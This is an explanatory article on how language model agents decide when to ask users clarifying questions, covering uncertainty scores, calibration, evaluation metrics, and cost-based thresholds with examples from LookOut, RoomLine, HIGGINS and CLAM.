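# Uncertainty thresholds for deciding when a language model agent should ask for clarification, and why they need tuning

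## How a threshold decides whether a model asks

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions on a user's behalf, such as searching a website, filling in a form or paying for something. Users often give an agent an *underspecified request*, which omits information the agent needs to do what they want. For example, "Book me a flight to London on Friday" doesn't specify the departure airport, the time of day, the price limit or which London airports are acceptable.

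The agent can make two kinds of error. It can guess wrong, for example by buying a non-refundable ticket to Gatwick for someone with a meeting next to Heathrow, which may cost a few hundred pounds. It can also ask a needless question, such as which airport the user prefers when only one flight on Friday has seats left. Answering takes a few seconds, but needless questions recur, and a user who has to confirm every detail might as well book the flight without the agent.

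The *clarification trigger* is the rule that decides, at a given moment, whether the agent asks the user or acts. A common design computes a number *u* for the model's uncertainty and compares it with a cut-off, the *threshold*, usually written τ or θ:

ask if *u* ≥ θ, otherwise act.

Some systems use *confidence* instead, a number from 0 to 1 that should equal the probability that the chosen action is right. The agent then asks when its confidence falls below the cut-off.

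The agent in Testoni and Fernández's *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time* (2024) plays a drawing game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and the other redraws it. For each object, the agent computes the probabilities that it is small, medium or large. The more evenly these are spread, the higher the agent's uncertainty *u*, and it asks about the size when *u* exceeds a threshold θ. Lowering θ therefore makes it ask more questions. The designer has to choose both how to measure *u* and where to set θ.

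### The scores and what they need

The oldest candidate measure of uncertainty is token probability. A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each one. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer, and a low product suggests uncertainty. A variant uses the probability the model gives the token "True" when asked whether its own proposed answer is true. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) named this P(True).

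Both versions take little computation, but the program needs access to the probabilities. OpenAI's programming guide *using logprobs* shows an option that returns them, with GPT-4 as the default model. For the later GPT-5 series, developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A user of Google's models reports a similar loss in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Forum posts are weak evidence of any company's policy, but these are consistent with Matsnev (2026). In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev rules out the method for agents on commercial models because most production interfaces hide the probabilities.

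With verbalized confidence, the prompt asks the model to write a number for its confidence next to its answer. This needs no special access to the model and almost no extra computation. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these numbers tend to be high and round.

Answer entropy takes more work. The program puts the same request to the model several times, groups the answers by meaning, and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it widely with ten samples per question. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, a judgement that a second language model makes. "Paris" and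 "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If *pᵢ* is the share of the samples in group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

This version uses only counts, so it works without token probabilities.

An agent deciding which airport to book draws five samples of its answer. If four are Heathrow and one is Gatwick, then *H* = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50. If three are Heathrow, one is Gatwick and one is Stansted, then *H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95. With θ = 0.7, the agent books Heathrow in the first case and asks in the second. Five samples can produce only seven different values of *H*, and none lies between 0.67 and 0.95, so every threshold in that gap leads to the same decisions. The largest possible value is ln 5 ≈ 1.61 with five samples and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 with ten, so even changing the number of samples can require a new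 threshold.

The remaining score describes the request rather than the answer. Before the model picks an action, Matsnev's prompt has it rate how incomplete the user's goal is. The score is 0 if the goal has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if at least one detail is open, and 1 if critical details are missing.

| Score | What the program needs | Computation per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Access to token probabilities | One run of the model |
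| Verbalized confidence | Text output only | One run |
| Answer entropy | Text output only | One run per sample, plus the grouping |
| Rating of the request | Text output only | One run |

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and sampling ten answers at every step requires ten times as much compute as sampling one. Much of the recent work on agents therefore uses uncertainty estimates that the model writes out itself.

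### Hard tasks, underspecified requests and useless questions

An agent can't tell from a high uncertainty score alone why it is uncertain. In Matsnev's example, a shopping agent has low confidence in its next click. The shop may have many similar products, which makes the right one hard to find, or the user may have typed "find me a shirt" without giving a colour or size. The user can help only in the second case. Matsnev therefore measures uncertainty about the request separately from confidence in the action given the agent's current understanding of the task, and uses the first to decide whether to ask. Lin and colleagues make the same distinction based on how the uncertainty can be resolved. In their view, the agent should ask the user when the request is ambiguous and look up information when the model lacks knowledge.

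In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured how poorly most uncertainty scores make this distinction. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several acceptable answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one was missing a detail needed to answer it. They then ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models.

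The methods' uncertainty scores rose when a question had several valid answers, although there was nothing to clarify. With *N* equally good answers, each gets a probability of about 1/*N*, and the uncertainty score rises to ln *N*. When the question was underspecified, scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers, because the models picked one reading and stuck to it. In the flight example, five samples of "Heathrow" give an entropy of zero whatever the user had in mind. This is worse for a clarification trigger than noise, because the score is low in the cases where the agent should ask. Some models' verbalized confidence did better on the underspecified questions, but this varied a lot between models. The experiment used short factual questions and no reasoning models, so the size of the effect may differ in current agents.

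Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, measure uncertainty without generating answers. They have a model list possible readings of a request, group the readings by meaning, and compute the entropy over those groups. Their method used between 4 and 26 times fewer output tokens than methods that also answer the request under each reading.

It can trigger useless questions, though. "What is the tallest building in the world?" has at least two readings, by tip height or by highest occupied floor, and both may give the same answer. Nahum and colleagues still count the question as ambiguous, since a follow-up question might depend on which reading was meant. But an agent would gain nothing by interrupting the user now, because every reading leads to the same action.

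*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) bases its trigger on that point. Suppose a user asks a database for total revenue. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and a fourth order is pending with no amount recorded. The request doesn't say whether to count pending orders, but the database skips missing values when it adds, so the total is $100 either way. The choice would matter only if someone filled in the missing amount with, say, $50. AskWise runs the candidate queries and asks about a choice only if it finds two runs that differ in that choice alone and give different results.

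On 120 sales tasks, a baseline that asked about every open choice asked the user four questions per task, and 79.11% of them concerned choices that could not change the result. AskWise averaged fewer than one question per task and always returned the right answer. Its perfect score is partly due to the set-up, in which simulated users answered truthfully and the correct reading was always among the candidates. Readings can also agree by chance. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues took 1,206 pairs of competing queries and swapped two values in one column of the data; 424 of these pairs agreed before the swap but disagreed after it. Still, whatever trigger an agent uses, the value of a question depends on whether the answer could change the action. This is called the *value of information*, the expected gain from hearing an answer before acting.

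### Calibration

A designer who sets θ to a confidence of 0.9 presumably wants the agent to act when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. This works only if the agent's confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right. If an agent states a confidence of 0.9 for each of 100 bookings and 90 turn out right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 70 do, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and the rule lets through 30 wrong bookings instead of 10. A designer can compute the threshold from how bad a mistake is compared with a question, but the result will be wrong if the agent's confidence isn't calibrated.

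Current models can greatly overestimate their chance of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. The model then stated its probability of solving each problem and attempted them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103.

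| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

A cut-off of 0.8 would have selected nine problems, and the model solved three of them. With only nine successes in all, the exact shares are unreliable, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

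The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can vary by task, so a designer can't measure it once and subtract it. On question answering, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. On telling AI-generated portraits from photographs, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that the same model's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. Newer models are not reliably better calibrated. The worst-calibrated model in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent at the time.

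Calibration is also not enough to make a score useful for deciding when to ask. An agent that is right 80% of the time and states 0.8 on every request is perfectly calibrated, but its score can't be used to pick out the requests that need clarification because it never varies. Calibration doesn't apply to some scores because they aren't probabilities. A 0.5 on Matsnev's scale, for example, means that at least one detail is open, not that something happens half the time.

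### Measuring the decision to ask

To grade a trigger, researchers usually take a set of requests, label each as underspecified or complete, and count how often the agent asks. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that fell on underspecified requests. *Recall* is the share of underspecified requests on which it asked. *F1* combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

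Suppose 40 of 100 requests are underspecified. At a low threshold, the agent asks for clarification on 50 requests, of which 30 are underspecified. Its precision is 30/50 = 0.60, its recall is 30/40 = 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.67. At a higher threshold, it asks on 20 requests, of which 18 are underspecified. Precision rises to 0.90, but recall falls to 0.45 and F1 to 0.60.

The low threshold has the higher F1. A user who hates interruptions might well prefer the high one, but F1 doesn't account for that preference or for how much harm a wrong ticket does. It can also make a poor trigger look better than it is. An agent that asks about every request gets an F1 of 0.57 on this set, and 0.67 on a set where half the requests are underspecified, as in the two benchmarks that Matsnev built.

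Human behavior can be an unreliable source of labels for when an agent should ask, because people often do not ask about missing details. In records of the drawing game, Testoni and Fernández found 2,274 opening instructions that mentioned an object without its size. Human players replied with a question 23% of the time, and only 27% of those replies were about size, so about 6% of the instructions led to a question about the missing detail. The agent's uncertainty predicted people's questions only slightly better than chance. People vary in how much risk they take, and some probably expect the detail to come later. Most benchmark builders therefore delete a detail from a complete request and label the result underspecified. This gives clean labels but does not guarantee that the missing detail matters.

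Precision, recall and F1 are each calculated at a single threshold, while *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes how the score performs across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen underspecified request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every underspecified request scores higher than every complete one. If two underspecified requests score 0.9 and 0.6 and two complete ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

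Uncertainty scores seem to detect wrong answers better than they detect ambiguous requests. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for answer entropy as a detector of wrong answers. For detecting ambiguous requests, Nahum and colleagues report 0.633 for their method and 0.609 for the best alternative that uses answers. The tests used different data and models, so the comparison is loose, but an AUROC of 0.633 is a weak basis for deciding when to ask.

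AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even a perfect AUROC doesn't determine where to put the threshold. Suppose one model rates underspecified requests between 0.30 and 0.45 and complete ones between 0.05 and 0.20, while another rates underspecified requests between 0.80 and 0.95 and complete ones between 0.55 and 0.70. Both have an AUROC of 1, but with θ = 0.5 the first model never asks and the second always does. A milder form of this problem appeared in the mathematics experiment, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, which made them somewhat useful for choosing which problems to try first, but were still about six times too high on average. Choosing the threshold requires other information, such as how serious each of the two errors is or a set of labelled examples. *Conformal prediction* uses such a set to pick a threshold with a chosen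 error rate.

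## Thresholds computed from costs: the LookOut assistant and spoken dialogue systems

A designer who knows what a mistake costs and what a question costs can compute the threshold instead of guessing it. Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability *p* and a wrong action loses *L*. A question costs *c*, and its answer settles the matter. If the agent acts now, it loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If it asks, it loses *c*. Asking is better when *c* < (1 − *p*)*L*, or

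*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

The table gives the confidence below which the agent should ask.

| | *L* = 1 | *L* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| *c* = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Only the ratio of *c* to *L* matters, so both can be measured in any shared unit. Suppose a ticket to the wrong airport costs the user £200, and they would pay 50p to avoid a question. The agent should then ask about the airport unless it is at least 99.75% sure. If a worse seat costs the same user only £2, the agent can guess the seat once it is 75% sure. A fixed confidence threshold is right for only one ratio of *c* to *L*, so it can't suit both decisions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) call such thresholds brittle in *Value of Information* and object that they need tuning for each task.

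The quantity (1 − *p*)*L* is the expected regret of acting now. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret to model when people act and when they ask.

### Questions that fail and scores that mislead

Some questions don't help, because the user ignores them, misunderstands them or doesn't know the answer. Suppose a question helps with probability *r* and otherwise leaves the agent with its original guess. Asking then loses *c* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)*L*, and it beats acting when

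*p* < 1 − *c*/(*rL*).

With *c* = 0.2 and *L* = 1, the cut-off falls from 0.80 to 0.60 if a question works only half the time (*r* = 0.5). If *r* is below *c*/*L*, the agent should never ask.

Wrong answers do more damage than useless ones. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember their users' preferences, models a choice between two options in which the user's answer is wrong with probability ε. An agent that follows the answer has an expected loss of *c* + ε*L*, so it should ask only when *p* < 1 − ε − *c*/*L*. With *c* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, the cut-off is 0.94 if one answer in ten is useless, but 0.85 if one in ten is wrong. The cut-off is lower for wrong answers because they replace a guess that is probably right, whereas a useless answer leaves the agent with that guess. *CAPTURE* offers no evidence on how often real users answer wrongly. Lin and colleagues give a rule of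 the same form, in which an agent should hand a decision to a human expert when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query.

A miscalibrated score shifts the cut-off too. Suppose an agent's stated confidence is 15 percentage points too high at every level. A designer who wants it to ask below a true probability of 0.80 has to set the cut-off for stated confidence at 0.95. To make it ask below a true probability of 0.95, the cut-off would have to be 1.10. Stated confidence can't exceed 1, so this agent should always ask. In Matsnev's tests of language model agents, stated confidence was too high for every method on every benchmark.

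To compute a threshold, a designer needs *c*, *L*, *r* and the curve that relates scores to true probabilities. Tuning by trial and error avoids estimating these four separately, but the resulting threshold still depends on all of them, so a change in any one can make it wrong.

The rule also assumes that the agent asks at most one question and then acts. When a request lacks two details, asking about either one alone may not be worthwhile even though asking about both is, and the agent can discover this only by looking ahead over several questions. Lin and colleagues therefore warn that the right threshold for a single decision may not be right for a whole task.

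### LookOut

LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype from the late 1990s, used this kind of calculation to decide whether to interrupt people reading their email. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains that when a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment or look at their calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment that the user could edit. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and listened for a spoken reply.

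The probability came from a linear support vector machine, a classifier that adds up weighted features of the text. Horvitz's team trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

To turn the probability into a decision, Horvitz assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the system does and what the user wants. The paper explains the method with graphs and no numbers, so the values below are only illustrative.

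| | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is 1.0*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.8*p*. Asking gives 0.8 + 0.1*p*, and doing nothing gives 1 − 0.7*p*. The system picks the option with the highest expected utility at the current *p*. Doing nothing is best up to *p* = 0.25, where it has the same expected utility as asking. Asking is best from there to about 0.86, and acting is best above that.

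Without the option to ask, there is only one threshold:

*p*\* = harm of an unwanted action / (harm of an unwanted action + benefit of a wanted one).

Here the harm is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the benefit is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7, so *p*\* is about 0.53. Adding the option to ask a question replaces this single threshold with a wide band of probabilities in which the system checks with the user. The simple rule gives the upper edge of the band. If a wanted action has utility 0, an unwanted one −*L* and a question −*c* in either case, asking and acting have equal expected utility when the probability that the user wants the action is 1 − *c*/*L*.

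The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone absorbed in another task. If that lowers its utility from 0.2 to 0, the threshold for acting rises from 0.86 to 0.89. A larger screen lowers this threshold because the window covers less of what the user is looking at. Someone in a hurry loses more when LookOut fails to help, which lowers the threshold for offering.

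Asking is never the best option if its utilities are low enough. If both were 0.25 lower in LookOut, the line for asking would lie below at least one of the other two at every value of *p*, so LookOut would never ask. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends the analysis to any number of options whose expected utilities are straight lines in *p*, with Horvitz's three as a special case.

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could change these and have the program recompute the two thresholds, or they could set the thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a threshold someone sets directly still implies a set of utilities. Under the simple rule, a person who chooses 0.9 is implicitly treating a mistake as ten times as bad as a question.

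How much an interruption disrupts the user also depends on its timing. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users read a message before opening the calendar, and found that this time rose with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used a model built from such data to decide how long to wait before offering help.

LookOut's probabilities may have been less sound than its utilities. Half of the training messages were about scheduling, and a classifier trained on such a mix tends to produce probabilities that fit that mix. If only one in ten of a user's messages was about scheduling, a score of 0.86 would mean a true probability of about 0.40, and LookOut would act when it should have asked. Horvitz describes no correction for this, although LookOut could retrain on its user's own mail, which should have reduced the error. The paper also doesn't give values for the default utilities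 or report any test of whether they suited users.

### RoomLine: costs from a regression

Spoken dialogue systems had to make a similar choice whenever a user spoke. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, count them among the forerunners of language models that choose between answering, asking and abstaining. In dialogue systems, the uncertainty came from speech recognition, which could get the words wrong even when the user had said everything necessary. The recognizer returned its best transcription with a confidence score, and if the score fell below a *rejection threshold*, the system discarded the utterance and tried to recover, for example by asking the user to repeat it. The trade-off was the same as for language models, since raising the threshold reduced misunderstandings but led to more needless repetition.

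Designers often chose an arbitrary threshold such as 0.3, or kept the one that came with the recognizer. The manual for the commercial recognizer Nuance gave a default of 45 out of 100 and strongly recommended not changing it. Other designers assumed that a misunderstanding was as harmful as a needless rejection, or twice as harmful. *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) instead proposed using recorded conversations to estimate how harmful each error is. Bohus's doctoral thesis, *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (2007), gives the full account.

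The data came from RoomLine, a system for reserving conference rooms. In a study with the threshold fixed at 0.3, 46 participants each attempted up to ten reservations, producing 449 conversations and 8,278 user turns. Annotators transcribed the speech, and Bohus used the transcripts to count how many items of information, such as a date or a room size, RoomLine had taken in correctly and incorrectly on each turn.

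Bohus then fitted a logistic regression to predict the log odds of a successful reservation from the average number of correct and incorrect items per turn. The coefficients serve as the value of a correct item and the cost of an incorrect one. Separate coefficients for each of RoomLine's 71 dialogue states would have meant estimating 142 numbers from 449 conversations, so Bohus sorted the states by hand into three groups, according to the kind of question RoomLine had just asked.

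| RoomLine's question | Value of a correct item | Cost of an incorrect item | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open ("How may I help you?") | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Yes or no | 3.39 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Other details, such as a start time | 2.53 | 3.56 | 0.61 |

To find the best threshold for a group, Bohus applied different cut-offs to the recorded scores and counted the correct and incorrect items each would have accepted. For questions about other details, the old threshold of 0.3 accepted 0.72 correct and 0.25 incorrect items per turn, which is worth 2.53 × 0.72 − 3.56 × 0.25 ≈ 0.93. A threshold of 0.61 accepts only 0.66 and 0.17, but the total rises to about 1.06. A wrong start time can ruin a reservation, so it makes sense to lose some correct items to keep wrong ones out.

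A threshold of 0 means that RoomLine should never reject an utterance. This matters a lot for open questions but little for yes-or-no questions, because the recognizer gave most yes-or-no answers high scores and any threshold up to 0.6 did about equally well. Costs only partly explain why it matters for open questions. The program that assigned the confidence scores was trained on calls to an earlier version of RoomLine, in which callers were exploring and their long sentences were mostly requests the system couldn't handle, so it gave long sentences low scores. Participants in the study had a definite reservation to make, and RoomLine usually interpreted their long sentences correctly. At the old threshold, it wrongly rejected 17.4% of utterances after open questions, compared with 2.0% and 1.7% in the other two groups.

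So the threshold of 0 partly makes up for inaccurate scores. Tuning on the raw score let Bohus do this without first turning the score into a probability, but it also made the result depend on one scoring program. If that program were retrained on the new conversations, the scores for long sentences would presumably rise, and a threshold above 0 might become best even if no cost had changed.

The cost estimates are uncertain. Those for incorrect items after open and yes-or-no questions have standard errors larger than the estimates, so they can't be distinguished from zero. The estimate for incorrect items in the remaining group is much better supported, at 3.56 with a standard error of 1.12. Bohus fitted each half of the data separately and got the same thresholds, which is some reassurance. Optimizing for the length of successful conversations also gave 0, 0 and 0.61, although 0.61 was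 then barely better than any other value from 0.2 upward.

Bohus projected that the new thresholds would raise the success rate from 82.75% to 87.16%. That figure comes from the same regression as the thresholds and assumes that the regression captures the effects of errors, not just correlations. Users might also behave differently once RoomLine rejected fewer of their sentences, and Bohus notes that only another experiment could settle this.

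### HIGGINS: costs in syllables

Gabriel Skantze's *Making grounding decisions* (2007) derives the costs from an analysis of the task. HIGGINS, a research system at KTH in Stockholm, guided pedestrians through a simulated city by voice. It had no direct information about the user's position, so it had to narrow it down from remarks such as "I can see a red building." The data contained 2,007 utterances from 16 native speakers of Swedish.

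Skantze measured cost as the total number of syllables spoken by the user and the system, because this predicted users' satisfaction better than the other measures of efficiency did. After hearing "red building", HIGGINS could accept the information silently, repeat it in passing ("Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?"), ask ("A red building?") or discard it. *M* is the number of syllables that a misunderstanding adds to the conversation, and *R* is the number needed to replace information that the system has discarded.

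| Option | Cost if HIGGINS heard correctly | Cost if it misheard |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | *M* |
| Repeat in passing | A short exchange | A short exchange + 0.82*M* |
| Ask | A short exchange + 0.33*R* | A short exchange |
| Discard | *R* | 0 |

The fractions are failure rates from the recordings. When HIGGINS repeated something it had misheard in passing, users failed to correct it 82% of the time. When it asked about something it had heard correctly, they failed to confirm it 33% of the time, and HIGGINS then discarded the information. Skantze suspects that many users didn't recognize a fragment like "Red?" as a question because the system's intonation was crude.

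*M* and *R* depend on what the user said. Seeing a mailbox rules out 78.2% of the possible positions in the city, while seeing a two-storey building rules out 11.8%. An average piece of information rules out 33.6% and takes 15 syllables to obtain. Skantze's formula treats the mailbox as equivalent to 3.7 average pieces, so *R* is about 56 syllables. If HIGGINS wrongly accepts a mailbox, it may rule out the user's true position and have to start again, which takes 97 syllables on average. The chance of this is 78.2%, so *M* is about 76 syllables.

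Mishearing the destination is worse, because HIGGINS may guide the user all the way to the wrong place. For "I want to go to an ATM", *M* is 261.6 syllables. Solving Skantze's cost functions for the probability that HIGGINS heard correctly gives these ranges:

| What HIGGINS heard | *M* | *R* | Discard | Ask | Repeat in passing | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mailbox | 76 | 56 | Below 0.11 | 0.11–0.76 | 0.76–0.83 | Above 0.83 |
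| A two-storey building | 11 | 5 | Below 0.71 | Never | Never | Above 0.71 |
| An ATM as the destination | 262 | 15 | Below 0.47 | 0.47–0.96 | Never | Above 0.96 |

At a probability of 0.8, HIGGINS should accept the two-storey building, repeat the mailbox in passing and ask about the ATM. It should never ask about the two-storey building, because a question takes almost as many syllables as the information is worth. The ATM row matches the simple rule, since a question near the upper cut-off takes about 9.2 syllables, including the risk that it fails, and 1 − 9.2/261.6 is about 0.96.

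The failure rates matter as much as the stakes. If users had confirmed every correct mailbox, asking would have been the best option from 0.07 to 0.95. A clearer question can therefore change the threshold even if the recognizer and the task stay the same. Skantze suggests comparing the fragments with full sentences such as "did you say red?", which have more syllables but might fail less often.

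These cut-offs apply to true probabilities, so HIGGINS also needed a calibration curve. A longer version of *Making grounding decisions*, included in Skantze's thesis, groups the recognized items by confidence score and plots the share that were correct in each group. A smooth curve fitted the points almost perfectly, so the scores could be converted into probabilities. But most of the scores lay close together in the middle of the range, so they did little to separate correct items from incorrect ones.

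Skantze didn't test the computed thresholds in live conversations. Counting syllables also doesn't capture how annoying users may find it to confirm things, even when the exchange is short. The number of syllables needed to establish a position varied considerably between participants, so the best thresholds probably differ between users.

Skantze's costs and RoomLine's both came from conversations recorded under hand-picked thresholds. New thresholds would change which errors occur and how long they take to repair, which would in turn change the costs used to compute those thresholds. To correct for this, Skantze proposes using the new thresholds, recording more conversations and estimating the costs again, repeating the process as necessary.

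## Question answering: CLAM's tuned threshold and INTENT-SIM's fixed budget of questions

Bohus and Skantze estimated how harmful questions and mistakes were before they set a threshold. Early work on clarification with large language models mostly skipped that step. CLAM, from 2022, uses a threshold tuned on sample questions. INTENT-SIM is allowed a limited number of questions instead of using a fixed threshold. Both date from the era of GPT-3 and Llama 2, and neither acts on a user's behalf, but researchers still use them as baselines.

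### CLAM

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, found that GPT-3 models could often tell that a question was ambiguous but almost never asked about it. CLAM, short for "clarify if ambiguous", therefore separates detecting the ambiguity from answering:

1. The program adds the user's question to a prompt of labelled examples. The prompt for trivia has five. "Who was the first woman to make a solo flight across this ocean?" has the label True, for ambiguous, and the same question about the Atlantic has the label False.
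2. It reads the log probability that the model gives to "True" as the label of the new question.
3. If this exceeds the threshold τ, the program adds a line announcing a clarifying question, which the model then writes. The user replies, and the model answers the original question with the whole exchange in view.
4. Otherwise, the model answers straight away.

Kuhn and colleagues set τ to −0.3 because this gave the highest accuracy on a held-out mix of ambiguous and clear questions. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, CLAM asks when the probability of "True" is above e^−0.3, or about 0.74.

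The main test used 200 trivia questions from TriviaQA and an ambiguous version of each. "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" A second language model played the user, with the clear version in its prompt so that it could explain who "she" was. In a manual check, 84% of the model's clarifying questions were appropriate, and the simulated user answered 98.8% of them correctly.

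The table compares CLAM with three simpler approaches on all 400 questions. The scores in the last two columns give less credit for a right answer if the system asked for clarification when the question was already clear.

| Method | Accuracy | Needless question: credit × 0.8 | Needless question: credit × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as usual | 34.25% | 34.25% | 34.25% |
| Tell the model to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.50% | 37.50% | 37.50% |
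| Always ask | 53.50% | 48.25% | 40.37% |
| CLAM | 54.75% | 54.40% | 53.88% |

Telling the model to ask helped little because it still rarely asked. CLAM and asking every time both beat the usual behavior by about 20 percentage points. Out of 400 questions, CLAM got 219 right and asking every time got 214. The benefit of CLAM's threshold was almost entirely in sparing the user needless questions, so its value depends on how bad a needless question is.

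### The price of a needless question

Kuhn and colleagues used the multiplier of 0.8 for their main results and call the value arbitrary. It takes away a fifth of the credit for a right answer if the model asked a needless question. This penalty is narrower than the cost *c* in the formula for computing thresholds, which applies to every question. There is no penalty for a needed question, or for a needless one if the final answer is wrong.

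When the scores were recalculated as a check, with multipliers from 0.5 to 1.0, CLAM came first every time. This supports the ranking of the methods but not the threshold of −0.3. With a multiplier of λ, CLAM's published scores fit the line 53 + 1.75λ, and those for constant asking fit 27.25 + 26.25λ. Rescoring the same answers with different multipliers should produce straight lines like these. From the slopes, one can work out that 7 of CLAM's right answers followed a needless question, compared with 105 for constant asking.

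CLAM might have asked for clarification on different questions if Kuhn and colleagues had retuned τ for each multiplier λ. At λ = 1, a needless question does no harm unless it derails the conversation, so a low threshold is best. A higher threshold makes sense at λ = 0.5, where a needless question halves the score for a right answer. The original tuning may have ignored this penalty, because its stated target was accuracy, a term the paper otherwise uses for the score without the multiplier.

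### The share of ambiguous questions

Half of CLAM's test questions were ambiguous, and the best threshold depends on that share too. Suppose that asking about an ambiguous question gains *G* on average and asking about a clear one loses *D*. If a given score is *R* times as common among ambiguous questions as among clear ones, and a share *s* of all questions is ambiguous, asking at that score pays when

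*R* > (*D*/*G*) × (1 − *s*)/*s*.

The last factor is 1 when half the questions are ambiguous and 9 when one in ten is. In the second case, the agent needs a signal nine times as strong before it asks, even though the model and the penalties for mistakes are the same.

For example, suppose *G* is 0.4 right answers and *D* is 0.1. A low threshold flags 95% of the ambiguous questions and 20% of the clear ones, while a high threshold flags 70% of the ambiguous questions and 5% of the clear ones. The table gives the net gain over never asking, in right answers per 200 questions.

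| Ambiguous questions | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.0 | 27.5 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

A designer who tuned on an even mix of ambiguous and unambiguous questions would pick the low threshold. If only 10 in 200 questions were ambiguous after release, an agent with that threshold would do no better than one that never asks.

CLAM's figures give rough estimates of *D* and *G*. About 52.5% of answers to clear questions were right, so with a multiplier of 0.8, a needless question lowered the expected score by about 0.105 (*D*). Asking raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from roughly 16% to 54.5%, a gain of about 0.385 (*G*). On an even mix of clear and ambiguous questions, asking therefore raises the expected score once the true probability of ambiguity exceeds 0.21. The tuned cut-off, τ, was 0.74. Either the model gave "True" too much probability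 on clear questions and tuning corrected for that, or a wide range of cut-offs worked about equally well. In the first case, a model with a different bias would need a different τ.

Even when a threshold is chosen for its precision, that precision still depends on the share of requests that are ambiguous. Nahum and colleagues tested six uncertainty scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AmbigQA, a dataset of real search questions. For each score, they used 30% of the data to find a threshold with a precision of at least 0.80, then applied it unchanged to the rest. Three of the six fell short, with precisions between 0.75 and 0.78. Two of those three led to only about a dozen clarifying questions each, so chance could explain their shortfall. The larger problem is that the researchers had balanced the data so that half the search questions were ambiguous. With that balance, a precision of 0.80 means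 four useful clarifying questions for every needless one. If one request in ten were ambiguous, the same threshold would produce nine needless questions for every four useful ones, a precision of 0.31.

### CLAM's prompt on other questions and models

Kuhn and colleagues tested the complete CLAM method on only one dataset, with one threshold. They also tested the detection step on three other sets of questions, with new labelled examples for each, but measured only AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold.

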